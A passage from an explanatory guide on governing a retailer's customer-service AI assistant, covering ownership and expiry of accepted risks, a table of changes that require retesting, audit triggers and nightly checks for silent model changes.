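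The owner must have the authority to refuse the exception, so the developer who needs it shouldn't be the owner. She should also read the nine wrong answers, because an average can hide a cluster of errors on one topic. If most of the nine concern broken items, the most common reason for a return, the assistant may give far more than 32 wrong answers a month.

Many exceptions become permanent because nothing happens when they expire. Here, code turns the feature off on the expiry date unless someone acts. To renew the exception, its owner should have to use the results from two months of real chats. If she leaves the company, her successor has to accept the risk again or let the exception lapse. Whoever approves the release should see all the open exceptions together, because some concern the same outcome. For example, a weak fraud score may be tolerable if staff catch most false claims,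 and weak staff approval may be tolerable if the score is good, but the two together may not be.

### Changes that reopen the review

A test result applies to the system as tested. The retailer needs a list of changes that make some of the results out of date. When one of these changes occurs, it can repeat only the affected tests.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
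| New model version | Measured rates for answers and attacks | All model-based criteria |
| New system prompt or judge's prompt | The same rates, even after a small edit | All model-based criteria |
| New tool | The list of outcomes and the list of paths | The outcome list, the path search and the tests for every tier |
| New data source | Assumptions about who can write text that the model reads, and what it can reveal | Attack campaigns, retrieval permissions and transcript tests |
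| New user group | The tiers, the sample of questions and perhaps the law on returns | Tests for every tier, and criterion 5A with the new group's questions |

A revised returns page counts as a new data source because it changes the correct answers in criterion 5A. Deterministic tests don't need the model, so the retailer can run them automatically with every software change, including changes that seem unrelated to the assistant.

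Some reviews should happen even if the retailer has changed nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for independent audits at least every 12 months, and after significant changes or when new risks emerge. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* add serious incidents and control failures as triggers. After an incident, the retailer should add the case to the relevant criterion so that later versions have to pass it.

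The model's supplier may also change something without announcing it. The retailer can watch for this by asking the assistant 100 questions every night and checking the answers with code. A question might ask for the last day to return a particular order, for example. Suppose the assistant normally gets 0.5 per cent of the answers wrong, and three or more wrong answers in a night set off an alarm. The alarm would go off by chance on about five nights a year. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, the alarm would have an 88 per cent chance of going off on the first night.
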